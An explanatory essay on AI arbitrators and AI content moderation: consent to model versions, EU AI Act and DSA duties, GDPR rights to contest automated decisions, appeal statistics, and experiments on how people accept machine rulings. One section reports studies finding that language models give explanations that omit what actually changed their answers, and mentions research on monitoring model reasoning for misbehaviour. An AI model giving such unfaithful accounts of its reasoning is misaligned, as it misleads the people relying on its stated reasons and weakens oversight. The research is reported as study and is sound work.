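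The remaining objection is that a model can't be held accountable for its decisions. A human arbitrator has to disclose conflicts of interest, can lose her place on a roster and has a reputation to protect. A model has nothing comparable, and its vendor may not know the case exists. The association has said that the human arbitrator is responsible for catching its AI's errors and that "accountability" stays human.

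That accountability is limited, because the association's rules protect both the association and the arbitrator from liability for anything they do or fail to do in the case. Human arbitrators usually have similar protection, partly so that losers can't sue them for ruling the wrong way. A losing party knows who endorsed the result but gets no compensation if it was careless. The makers of an automated arbitrator could agree to compensate parties for certain proven errors, such as a missed document or an invented precedent. A small business might value that compensation more than a named person's endorsement.

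### Two awards in court

Courts have had few chances to consider these questions. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game company asked a federal court in California to overturn an arbitration award, alleging that the human arbitrator had combined claims without the customer's consent and used ChatGPT to decide the case. The case seemed an ideal test of whether an arbitrator may delegate the decision to a model.

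In December 2025, the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT or whether it would have mattered if he had. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount in dispute fell short of the $75,000 that federal courts require when they hear a case because the parties come from different states.

On April 22, 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a Canadian court set aside an arbitrator's award that contained invented legal authorities. The dispute was between an association of residential care providers and Quebec's public health agency. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision against overreliance on AI and discusses how much reliance is too much. Arbitrators can object to overreliance and still use AI for research, summaries or drafting.

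Law360 also asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI when the award contains no obvious blunders. Invented authorities are useful evidence because an arbitrator who looked them up would have found that they didn't exist. As models get better and arbitrators learn to check citations, that evidence will become rarer. An arbitrator could then let a model decide the entire case and sign an award that looks flawless.

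An American court might not have helped the losing side even if it had seen the invented authorities. Horton explains that courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as an arbitrator exceeding her powers, engaging in misconduct or showing bias, and that they generally can't review her reasoning. He doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough. Because courts will rarely overturn a bad award, what the parties agreed to is especially important.

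Clear consent changes what the loser can complain about. LaPaglia said he had hired a human arbitrator and got ChatGPT instead. A builder who opted in to the association's process can't object that an AI made a preliminary decision, because he agreed to that. But he also agreed to human review, so he could argue that an arbitrator who signed without reading had exceeded her powers. This would be hard to prove, because he has never seen the AI's draft and can't question her about it. If the association kept a record of each edit and released it to a court on request, the promise of human review would be much easier to enforce.

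### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI arbitrators but has not decided whether their awards are binding. Its AI Act classes as "high-risk" any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research facts and law and apply the law to a case. The category also includes systems meant "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", as Akin Gump notes. According to the Act's preamble, this covers proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. An AI that drafts binding awards would probably be high-risk, but a tool that only schedules hearings would not.

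Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. It must manage risks, use suitable training and testing data, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Deployers must carry out the human oversight the provider specifies, monitor the system's performance, keep logs and report serious incidents. An arbitration body that builds its own tool on another company's model could be both provider and deployer. It could not meet its duties just by pointing to the model's vendor.

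Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to December 2, 2027 for this category. The delay gives arbitration bodies more time to prepare, but a party who opts in before the new date can't count on these protections. A dispute between two American firms over a building in Ohio would normally fall outside the Act anyway.

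The logs could be the most useful part for a losing party. If they recorded which model version produced the draft and what the human changed, they would contain much of the evidence the builder needs to show that nobody reviewed his case. But a duty to keep logs does not by itself entitle him to see them, and even with better records, he would not have given informed consent to a clause he never noticed.

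### Which model did the parties agree to?

A party can agree to a particular model version, to a model family, or to whatever model the vendor supplies when the dispute begins. Consent to one exact version is the most informed, because both sides can test it before they sign. A contractor and a property developer, for example, could each run twenty old disputes through it, with the names removed, and decide whether the results are acceptable. If both then accept that version, the loser of a later dispute has little ground to complain about its general approach.

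Contracts often outlast AI models. A building may take three years to finish, and its roof may start leaking two years after that. By then, the vendor has probably retired the version named in the clause. A similar problem arose when the National Arbitration Forum stopped taking consumer cases while thousands of contracts still named it. Some courts appointed a substitute arbitrator, as the Federal Arbitration Act allows, while others held that the parties had agreed to arbitrate only in that forum, so the clause was unenforceable without it. Courts would face the same question if a clause named a retired model.

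Naming only the model family avoids this problem, but gives the parties much less certainty about how the arbitrator will rule. The Kleros researchers, writing for Wolters Kluwer, point out that parties don't control when models update, and in their experiment a new version of Claude ruled for consumers far less often than the previous one. A customer who accepted "Claude" as arbitrator in 2026 can hardly have agreed to the way Anthropic's next release would apply the burden of proof.

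Open-ended consent is common in ordinary arbitration and isn't always unfair. Parties often let an institution appoint an arbitrator they have never met, under rules that may change before they have a dispute. For example, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) took effect on November 3, and an amended version was in force by the following February 18. Each case follows the version in effect on the day of filing, so later amendments don't apply to cases already under way.

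The rules contain no similar promise about the model. They don't require the association to name the version that wrote the draft, to keep it fixed during a case, or to let a party object to it, though a party can object to the human arbitrator. In effect, the parties consent to the association, its process and the arbitrator who signs. That can be enough while she decides the case herself, since she can correct the draft if a new version leans too far toward one side. The more she relies on the draft, the more the parties need to have agreed to the model too.

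Agreeing to use whatever model the vendor later supplies is hardest to defend when no human reviews the ruling and one side chose the vendor. This lets a company outside the dispute change the standard after the parties have signed. An independently kept list of approved models would make such consent more reasonable, provided the parties were told which version would be used and could still ask for a human.

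Two firms could write most of this into a contract in a few lines. They could name the version they tested, say who may approve a replacement, require that person to test it on their old disputes first, and fall back on a human arbitrator if they can't agree. The buyer of the late parcel will never negotiate such a clause. She would be better protected if she were offered AI arbitration after the parcel was late, with the model version named and a person available to decide the dispute if she declined.

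## Can the losing side contest the ruling?

The buyer of the late parcel might accept AI arbitration and lose, and the forum member whose comment disappeared never had a say in which model judged it. Either may want to contest the ruling. Courts set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, so most of the evidence about contesting rulings comes from online platforms, whose European users now have several ways to appeal.

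### What the loser needs

A person who wants to contest a ruling needs seven things, and a deployer that rents its model from an outside vendor may be unable to provide some of them. For the member with the affectionate swear word, they are:

| What he needs | What can go wrong with a rented model |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model decided | The message says "removed by the moderators", who only accepted a label |
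| Reasons | A classifier gives a score, and a language model's reasons may not be the cause of its ruling |
| The evidence | The model read one comment without the conversation, and only the vendor has the training ratings |
| A different reviewer | The forum runs the appeal through the same model, or a moderator sees the label before the comment |
| A deadline | The appeal takes so long that the conversation is over, or the vendor has retired the model |
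| A remedy | The forum restores the comment, but the model flags a similar one the next day |
| A way to change the rule | The forum can edit its prompt or threshold, but only the vendor can retrain the model |

A failure in one part often makes the others less useful. If the member doesn't know that a model flagged his comment, he may spend his appeal accusing a moderator of holding a grudge. If he knows about the model but can't find out that it wasn't given the conversation, he won't think to mention that the other man is a friend.

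His critic needs the same things but will probably get fewer of them. When a model decides that a comment is acceptable, the forum has nothing to remove and may not send a message, so the critic may never learn that there was a ruling.

### When the stated reasons are not the cause

A language model can write a persuasive paragraph for almost any ruling, because it produces its reasons as it produces all its text, by predicting plausible words. Any reasons it writes after the verdict cannot have caused it. Even when the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the verdict but still omit something that mattered more, such as the dialect of the comment.

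In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They showed models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They justified (A) on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints into questions for models that reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

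Those models are now old, and some evidence favours newer ones. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the written reasoning of most leading models was fairly useful for detecting misbehaviour, and that longer reasoning was generally more useful. But vendors often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, and the member would probably receive a sentence or two. None of these experiments involved moderation. The nearest evidence is Chance and Chang's audit, in which models explained their rulings on the n-word without mentioning Black people.

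People also invent reasons after the fact. A moderator who dislikes a member may rule against a comment, cite the rule on swearing, and believe that was her reason. Her written reasons are still useful, because a second moderator can check whether the rule covers the comment, and a model's reasons are useful in the same way. If the only question is whether the comment broke the rule, it doesn't matter much where the argument came from.

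If a member suspects that the model treated him worse because of his dialect, the forum should run his comment repeatedly, with and without the dialect, instead of relying on the model's explanation. A discriminatory ruling can come with an explanation that seems sensible and never mentions dialect. If the original loses nine times out of ten and the rewritten version loses only once in ten, the member has much better evidence than any explanation could give him.

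### Three ways to appeal under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets out platforms' obligations to users whose content or accounts they restrict in the EU, including a three-step process for users who lose.

The first is a statement of reasons under Article 17. The platform must tell the user what it has restricted, the facts it relied on, which law or which of its own rules the content broke, and how to appeal. It must also disclose whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision. This only partly covers the notice in the table's first row, because the platform does not have to name the model, its version or its vendor, so an accurate statement could still leave the member unaware that Jigsaw exists.

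The user can next file an internal complaint under Article 20, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces. Filing is free, and the user has at least six months to do it. People who reported content can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse a mistaken decision "without undue delay" and send a reasoned reply. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

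A platform may therefore let a model make the first decision alone, as happened in 43% of the cases in the Commission's database, but it must involve a person in the appeal. The article doesn't specify how much that person must do. It doesn't forbid the platform from running the appeal through the same model and giving the reviewer its recommendation. It also sets no specific deadline for a reply.

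Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven such bodies, all currently free for users because the platforms pay. The platform has to engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. Lawmakers made the decisions non-binding because experts feared binding ones would privatise the courts.

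None of the three steps lets the user change the rule. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, and the rest dealt with content reported as illegal. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, mainly checks whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. It doesn't comment on general policy in its decisions. A member can win there by arguing that a platform misapplied its definition of toxicity, but probably not by arguing that the definition is wrong.

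The Act also exempts small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, from the second and third steps. A small firm that runs a forum must give the member reasons but does not have to offer a formal appeal. If the same friends talked on Reddit, all three steps would apply, at least to decisions that Reddit itself makes, because the Commission designated it as a very large platform in August 2026, as *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports.

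### Who has to explain a score?

European data protection law also gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, whatever the platform's size. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

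An organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to cut off drivers it suspected of fraud as automated, because it found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number and the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain it, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

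In February 2025, the Court explained what such a person can demand, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

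The Court's standard is harder for language models to meet than it may seem. A model can write an intelligible justification for its decision, but nobody can be sure that it describes the principles the model actually applied. The Court also suggested showing how different data would have changed the result, which suits these models much better because the forum can change the comment and run the model again.

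There are good reasons to doubt that the SCHUFA ruling would apply to Jigsaw, even though SCHUFA's situation resembles that of a toxicity classifier whose labels the moderators nearly always accept. SCHUFA held a profile of the woman, whereas a classifier scores a sentence. Vendors also often process data on the deployer's behalf, which leaves the deployer with most of the duties. And losing one comment on a hobby forum is probably not a significant effect, though losing an account that someone uses to earn a living could be. Regulators do interpret "decision" broadly. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that a platform's automated choice of what to show someone could count as a decision if it has serious consequences.

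In most cases, the deployer must answer for the ruling, even if it can't see inside the vendor's model. The Digital Services Act requires the company that hosts the content to give reasons, wherever its labels come from. Peers notes that the Commission also designated ChatGPT in August 2026, but as a very large search engine. OpenAI is therefore answerable for its search service, but a forum's members have no obvious claim against it over labels the forum buys from it.

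A deployer can make rulings easier to contest by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to identify the version behind each ruling, keep logs and allow tests. A small forum will rarely have the bargaining power to get these terms. It would be easier for the forum to have a moderator read the comment and the conversation, decide the appeal herself and write down her reasons. The member still wouldn't know why the classifier flagged him, but the moderator's decision would replace the classifier's, and she could answer questions about it.

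### How appeals work in practice

According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

The average combines very different reversal rates. A blog post, *DSA appeals do they work*, gives rates of 9.6% for YouTube, 11.8% for Snapchat, 67.1% for Amazon and 93.5% for the clothing retailer SHEIN. Marketplaces may remove many harmless products and restore them on review. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but did not break down the results.

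Far fewer disputes reach an independent body. The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Use has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts more than 65,000 disputes since the centre opened in November 2024, including 43,000 in the year to September 2026.

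Appeals Centre Europe decides most disputes without reviewing the content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, which took 65 days on average. In 7,378 of them (72%), the platform didn't send the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform in 1,714 of those (59%). Users won 88% of all decisions, but that figure includes the defaults, which show only that the platform failed to cooperate.

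Suspended users have done worst. More than 4,600 eligible disputes concerned suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of them. Some platforms said they could not find the content. Across all platforms, the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned about a third. A suspended user might wait two months for reviewers who never saw the content to issue a non-binding ruling in her favour.

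More recently, Appeals Centre Europe has reported some improvement in Meta's sharing of content for account suspensions, but Google sent only two of the more than 850 items the centre requested between October 2025 and September 2026. The centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review in that period, though this doesn't necessarily mean that moderation got worse. Fraud and scams were the most common subject of eligible disputes between April and September 2026, and the centre had already been overturning an unusually large share of those decisions.

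Organisations also affect the figures by choosing which cases to submit. In the year to March 2026, over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes came from three civil society groups that had collected hate speech the platforms left up. The centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Its overturn rates cover only the disputes that people bring, so they are a poor guide to how platforms treat everyone else.

Winning can lead to a remedy but does not guarantee one. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by the three civil society groups. It knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out, and it doesn't know what happened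 to most of the others.

The centre has an interest in all this, since platforms' fees support it and it wants them to cooperate more. It also began with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. But the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study from November 2026, identifies several of the same problems, including how information is exchanged, how platforms tell users that these bodies exist, and whether platforms carry out the decisions.

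Sullivan and colleagues blame the fees. A laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec found that outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate, but the reviewers' rulings were binding, and users paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. In the real system, users choose among competing bodies, none of which now charges them, and platforms pay even when they were right. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They run a working group for platforms, and platforms would save money if fewer people complained. Charging users a fee would discourage frivolous disputes, but it would also discourage people whose dispute is about a single comment.

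Regulators have focused on making appeals easier to file. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to simplify how users report content and challenge decisions. Reporting will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and notes that unjustified account suspensions remain unsolved.

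### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Suppose a model removes 10,000 comments in a year, 5% of them wrongly, and members appeal 300 of the removals. If members appealed wrongful and correct removals at the same rate, 15 of the appeals would concern wrongful removals. A perfect reviewer would overturn those 15, so the overturn rate would equal the model's 5% error rate.

People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose that 100 of the 300 appeals concern wrongful removals. The same perfect reviewer would now overturn 33% of appeals, although the model is no less accurate. If she deferred to the model in half of the cases where it was wrong, she would overturn only 50 appeals, or 17%, and her errors would make the forum's figures look better.

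Very different models can also produce the same overturn rate. In each row below, members file 300 appeals, 100 of them justified, and the reviewer makes no mistakes:

| Wrongful removals | Share of those that members appeal | Overturn rate | Wrongful removals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 100% | 33% | 0 |
| 500 (5%) | 20% | 33% | 400 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 5% | 33% | 1,900 |

A 30% reversal rate could therefore come from an excellent model or a terrible one. Making appeals easier could correct more mistakes and still lower the rate, because it could attract weaker cases. If Meta's reversal rate falls after its changes, that alone won't show that its decisions have improved.

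*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains that the number of successful appeals sets a minimum for the number of errors, because in each one the platform admits that a removal was wrong. If 100 out of 10,000 removals are successfully appealed, at least 1% were wrong. This minimum holds no matter who chose to appeal, because any errors that nobody appealed would only add to the total.

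If the forum had promised that no more than 0.5% of its removals would be wrong, these appeals would show that it broke its promise. Some reversals may not be admissions of error, for example if a moderator restored a comment out of kindness or after learning something new. But at least half of the 100 reversals would have to be of that kind for the forum to have possibly kept its promise.

The true error rate can be far above the minimum. Even if the reviewer was right to reject the other 200 appeals, nobody has checked the 9,700 removals that weren't appealed, so the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 98%. To narrow that range, the forum has to review a random sample of removals. If it checked 400 and found 20 mistakes, it could estimate the error rate at 5%, give or take about two percentage points.

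Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, present a theory that they have not tested on real records. They point out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish an indicator of accuracy but doesn't define accuracy or make platforms set a target in advance, so outsiders usually have no target to check the published figure against. An error here also means a departure from the platform's own policy. If that policy treats affectionate swearing as toxic, the ruling on the member's comment will not count as a mistake in either appeals or a random sample.

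For the people affected, the last column of the table matters more than the overturn rate. In the middle row, the appeals system works perfectly but still leaves 400 of 500 wrongful removals in place. Whenever an appeal succeeds, a forum could help some of those members by finding similar removals and reversing them without waiting for more appeals.

### Do reviewers correct the model or defer to it?

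Platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions, so reviewers don't always accept the first result, although nobody has published how many of those decisions came from models. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its first decisions are accurate, that its users file weaker complaints, or that its reviewers defer more to the first decision.

An experiment can separate these explanations because the researchers know when the AI is wrong. In Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues' *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), 450 people looked through a simulated social media feed and reported posts that were illegal under German law. One group had no help, a second saw one legal category that the AI had selected, with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several categories, with none selected. For each person who had help, the AI was right about one of the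 two illegal posts and wrong about the other.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct category more often than people who saw a single recommendation. The single recommendation saved time when it was right. But it did not improve the reasons people wrote, and in some cases their reasons were worse than those of people who had no help. The participants were ordinary users reporting posts. Professional reviewers might be better at resisting a bad recommendation, though having hundreds of cases to get through could have the opposite effect.

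A second human check can have little effect even without AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a platform's reviewers share its policies, training and software, so they may miss what the model misses.

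A forum can reduce a moderator's deference to the model by having her read the comment and its conversation, and write down her view, before she sees the model's label. It can also measure her deference by occasionally adding a removal it knows to be wrong to her queue. Her review is a useful check on the model if she overturns 18 out of 20 of these removals, but if she overturns only 6, a member who appeals will usually get the model's answer.

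### Appeals that cannot change anything

Even a well-designed appeal may not make people feel that a decision was fair. Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) compared several forms of appeal against automated moderation decisions in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of the forms improved participants' ratings of the decision's fairness or their sense of accountability, trust or control.

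The experiment shows that being able to complain doesn't by itself make people feel fairly treated. *AppealMod* (2023) notes that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome, so every one of them lost. Someone who writes a careful appeal and gets the same answer has little reason to think better of the system. The experiment didn't test whether people would feel differently if appeals sometimes succeeded.

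In their appeals, many participants asked for a person to review the case. Some objected to automated moderation altogether or questioned whether the platform should moderate such content. *AppealMod* describes related research in which social media users ranked communication, especially direct contact with human moderators, among the three best ways to make decisions easier to contest.

Most appeal forms have no place for an objection to the rule or to the use of a model. A reviewer who receives such an objection can only check whether the comment broke the existing rule, and will probably reject the appeal. The forum's moderators would learn more if they kept these objections and reread them when revising the policy prompt or considering a new vendor. If forty members have complained in a year that the model can't tell banter from abuse, that is a reason to change the prompt or the model,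 even if all their appeals failed.

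## Do people accept rulings made by machines?

If forty members complain that a forum's model can't tell banter from abuse, their complaints show that some people reject its rulings, but not whether they would have accepted the same rulings from a human moderator. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people accept a court's decision. More recently, researchers have described a decision to people and varied whether a person or a machine made it.

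### Why some losers accept a ruling

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known researcher on procedural justice, the idea that people judge an authority by how it reaches decisions as well as by what they get. People who lose accept the result more readily if they could tell their side and if the decision-maker treated them with respect and seemed neutral.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) summarises two explanations of why it matters to people to tell their side. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker stressed that a party who can argue may change the result. Later research found that people value speaking even when it has little influence, because inviting them to speak treats them as members of the community. A hearing does not have this effect if they feel that no one listened or regard it as a sham. Giving reasons for the ruling also helps, and losers ask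 for reasons more often than winners do.

An institution can also build up goodwill that carries over from one decision to the next. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, give the example of *Bush v. Gore*, in which the United States Supreme Court decided the contested 2000 presidential election. Compliance was swift, and the Court's standing did not measurably fall. A model that a forum has just installed has no such goodwill.

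In most experiments on machine rulings, each participant reads a short story about a dispute, learns whether a person or an algorithm decided it, and rates the decision on a numbered scale. Researchers randomly choose which version each participant reads, so a clear difference between the groups' average ratings should come from whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. The method's weakness is that participants have no stake in the dispute.

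### John Smith loses every time

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues had 1,710 people in the United States read about a man called John Smith. In one version, he wanted a $2,500 refund for a camera that he said had a smudge on the lens. In the others, he wanted bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost. The story also varied whether he had a hearing and whether an outsider could follow the decision-maker's reasoning. In March 2021, another 5,086 people read versions of the bail story. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating of the procedure's fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7:

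| Change to the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Outsiders can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, the human judge's average rating was about a third of a standard deviation higher than the algorithm's, so many people who read about the algorithm still rated it higher than others rated the human judge.

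An algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasoning scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. This comparison favors the algorithm, since a human judge who offered both would still score higher. But it is fair for a forum whose moderators spend ten seconds on a flag and give no reasons.

A hearing before an algorithm helped, even though John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the benefit of this hearing and that of a hearing before a person. They mention older research in which people applied social rules to computers while knowing that the rules made no sense there. For example, people rated a computer more gently when the request for the rating appeared on that same computer.

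Chen and colleagues also tried to work out why the algorithm scored lower. Participants estimated how often the decision-maker was right, and rated how thorough it was, how well it understood John and how good a chance he had to speak. Lower estimates of accuracy explained 29.3% of the fairness gap, lower ratings of thoroughness 27.3%, understanding 12.0% and the chance to speak only 2.0%. Participants thought the algorithm was less accurate than the judge even though the story had described both as highly accurate.

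If these figures are right, a deployer could narrow the gap by publishing good evidence of accuracy, at least for disputes that have an agreed answer. The 2% concerns only the difference between judge and algorithm. It doesn't mean that people are indifferent to speaking, since a hearing raised the ratings of both.

The percentages are less certain than the fairness gap. They depend on an assumption that nobody can verify, roughly that no hidden attitude affected both the fairness ratings and the other answers. Participants rated fairness first and estimated accuracy three questions later. Someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge could have called the procedure unfair and then given a low accuracy estimate to match.

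People may also be more reluctant to use a machine judge than their trust ratings suggest. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked 608 Americans in one experiment and 1,214 in another to imagine an amicable divorce. In both, average trust on a nine-point scale was about 6.6 for a human judge and 5.7 for an algorithm. In the second experiment, average willingness to take the case to court, on an eleven-point scale, was 8.3 for the human judge and 5.4 for the algorithm. With a gap that large, a random participant offered the human judge would be more willing to go to court than one offered the algorithm about three times in four. Participants were reluctant to use the algorithm even though they expected it to be faster and cheaper.

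Some of the divorces were simple, some had complicated finances, and some involved emotional difficulties such as a partner's mental illness. Emotional difficulties lowered trust in the algorithm, while complicated finances made no clear difference. In the second experiment, both lowered trust in the human judge. Because the couple had agreed to separate and participants answered before any ruling, Yalcin and colleagues measured whether people would take a case to an algorithm, not whether they would accept a ruling against them.

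### Agreement with the result

Pan and colleagues tested content moderation, where most people who judge a ruling are bystanders. They collected 58 Facebook posts on subjects such as vaccines and electoral fraud, and kept nine that people strongly disagreed about. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each to remove a post or leave it up. They told the users that each decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users, but the outcomes were chosen at random.

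After each decision, participants rated their satisfaction with it, the trustworthiness and fairness of the process, and whether Facebook should keep using it and give it authority. Pan and colleagues added these ratings into a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points above algorithms and 1.7 above juries. The sample was too small to distinguish the other differences from chance.

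At the end, participants compared the four processes directly:

| Process | Most impartial | Least impartial | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 9% | 46% | 14% | 35% |
| Algorithm | 51% | 13% | 30% | 34% |
| Expert panel | 28% | 8% | 41% | 9% |
| Jury of users | 18% | 36% | 28% | 27% |

Half of the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, yet slightly more people called it the least trustworthy than called it the most trustworthy. Many explained that it has no agenda but can't handle nuance and context. According to Tyler's theory, neutrality is one of the main things people want, but it was not enough here.

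Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. The legitimacy score differed by about 7.4 points between people who most wanted the opposite outcome and people who most wanted the one they saw, four times the expert panel's lead over the algorithm. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, since one of its five questions asked how satisfied people were with the decision. But Pan and colleagues got consistent results when they analysed each question separately.

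The experiment also showed no sign that agreeing with the decision mattered less for some processes than for others. If expert panels made unwelcome decisions easier to accept, their lead should have been larger among people who disagreed with the decision. With 93 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of this kind.

The stories about John Smith show something similar. With a human judge, people rated the procedure in the refund case one point lower than in the bail case and 1.4 points lower than in the manslaughter case. Both differences are at least twice as large as the effect of replacing the judge with an algorithm. This is probably because people thought John deserved his refund, and had less sympathy for a robber who had caused a bank teller to die of fright.

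### Where the studies disagree

Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy find that people in this research generally credit machines with accuracy, consistency and impartiality, and humans with discretion and empathy. In one study they cite, 87.7% of respondents thought machine learning would make legal outcomes more certain, including respondents who preferred a human judge.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. Chen and colleagues expected people to mind an algorithm more in a manslaughter case, which calls for moral judgment, than in a dispute about a smudge, but they found no significant difference. The emotional details in Yalcin and colleagues' divorce case did make a small difference. The first John Smith experiment could have missed an effect that small because it divided its participants among 24 versions of the story.

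The studies also disagree about empathy. Chen and colleagues found that it explained little of the gap, at least if "understood John's perspective" is a fair measure of empathy. In another experiment that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe, people trusted a judge more if they thought the judge was empathetic, whether it was human or AI, and they saw the human judge as much more empathetic.

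Some people prefer a machine to decide. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an experiment on redistributing money, over 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to make the decision. Worry about human bias did not explain the choice. Yet participants rated the decisions more favourably when a person had made them. The ratings depended mainly on participants' own material interests and ideas of fairness. The process people say they want in a survey may therefore not predict how they will feel about the ruling they get.

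Acceptance also depends on the machine's role. *Can Computers Be Fair?* (Sela, 2018) compared software with people as online mediators and arbitrators, then asked the disputants about the experience. Yalcin and colleagues report that disputants viewed the procedure positively when software mediated and negatively when it arbitrated. This fits the fact that a party can refuse a mediator's proposal but not an arbitrator's decision. Similarly, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite *Algorithms in the court* as finding that people view AI more favourably than humans in the early stages of a case and less favourably in the later ones.

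Some of the reluctance may come from what people expect a machine to decide. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 2,664 participants predicted how human and computer judges would rule on limited evidence. Participants expected the computer to convict more often. A defendant who shares this expectation has a reason to avoid a computer judge, apart from any concern about respect or being heard. A crime victim might prefer a computer judge for the same reason.

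### After ChatGPT

Nearly all of these experiments took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. When participants read "algorithm", they probably imagined something like a credit score. Today's models can ask John when he noticed the smudge, answer his arguments one by one and write him a sympathetic letter. If people objected to machine rulings because a machine can't listen, newer models should have weakened that objection.

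Knowing the source still seems to matter, though. In experiments on legal advice that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. People relied more on the lawyer when they knew that a lawyer had written the advice. A deployer has to tell the parties that a model decided, so it can't assume that the results of blind tests will hold.

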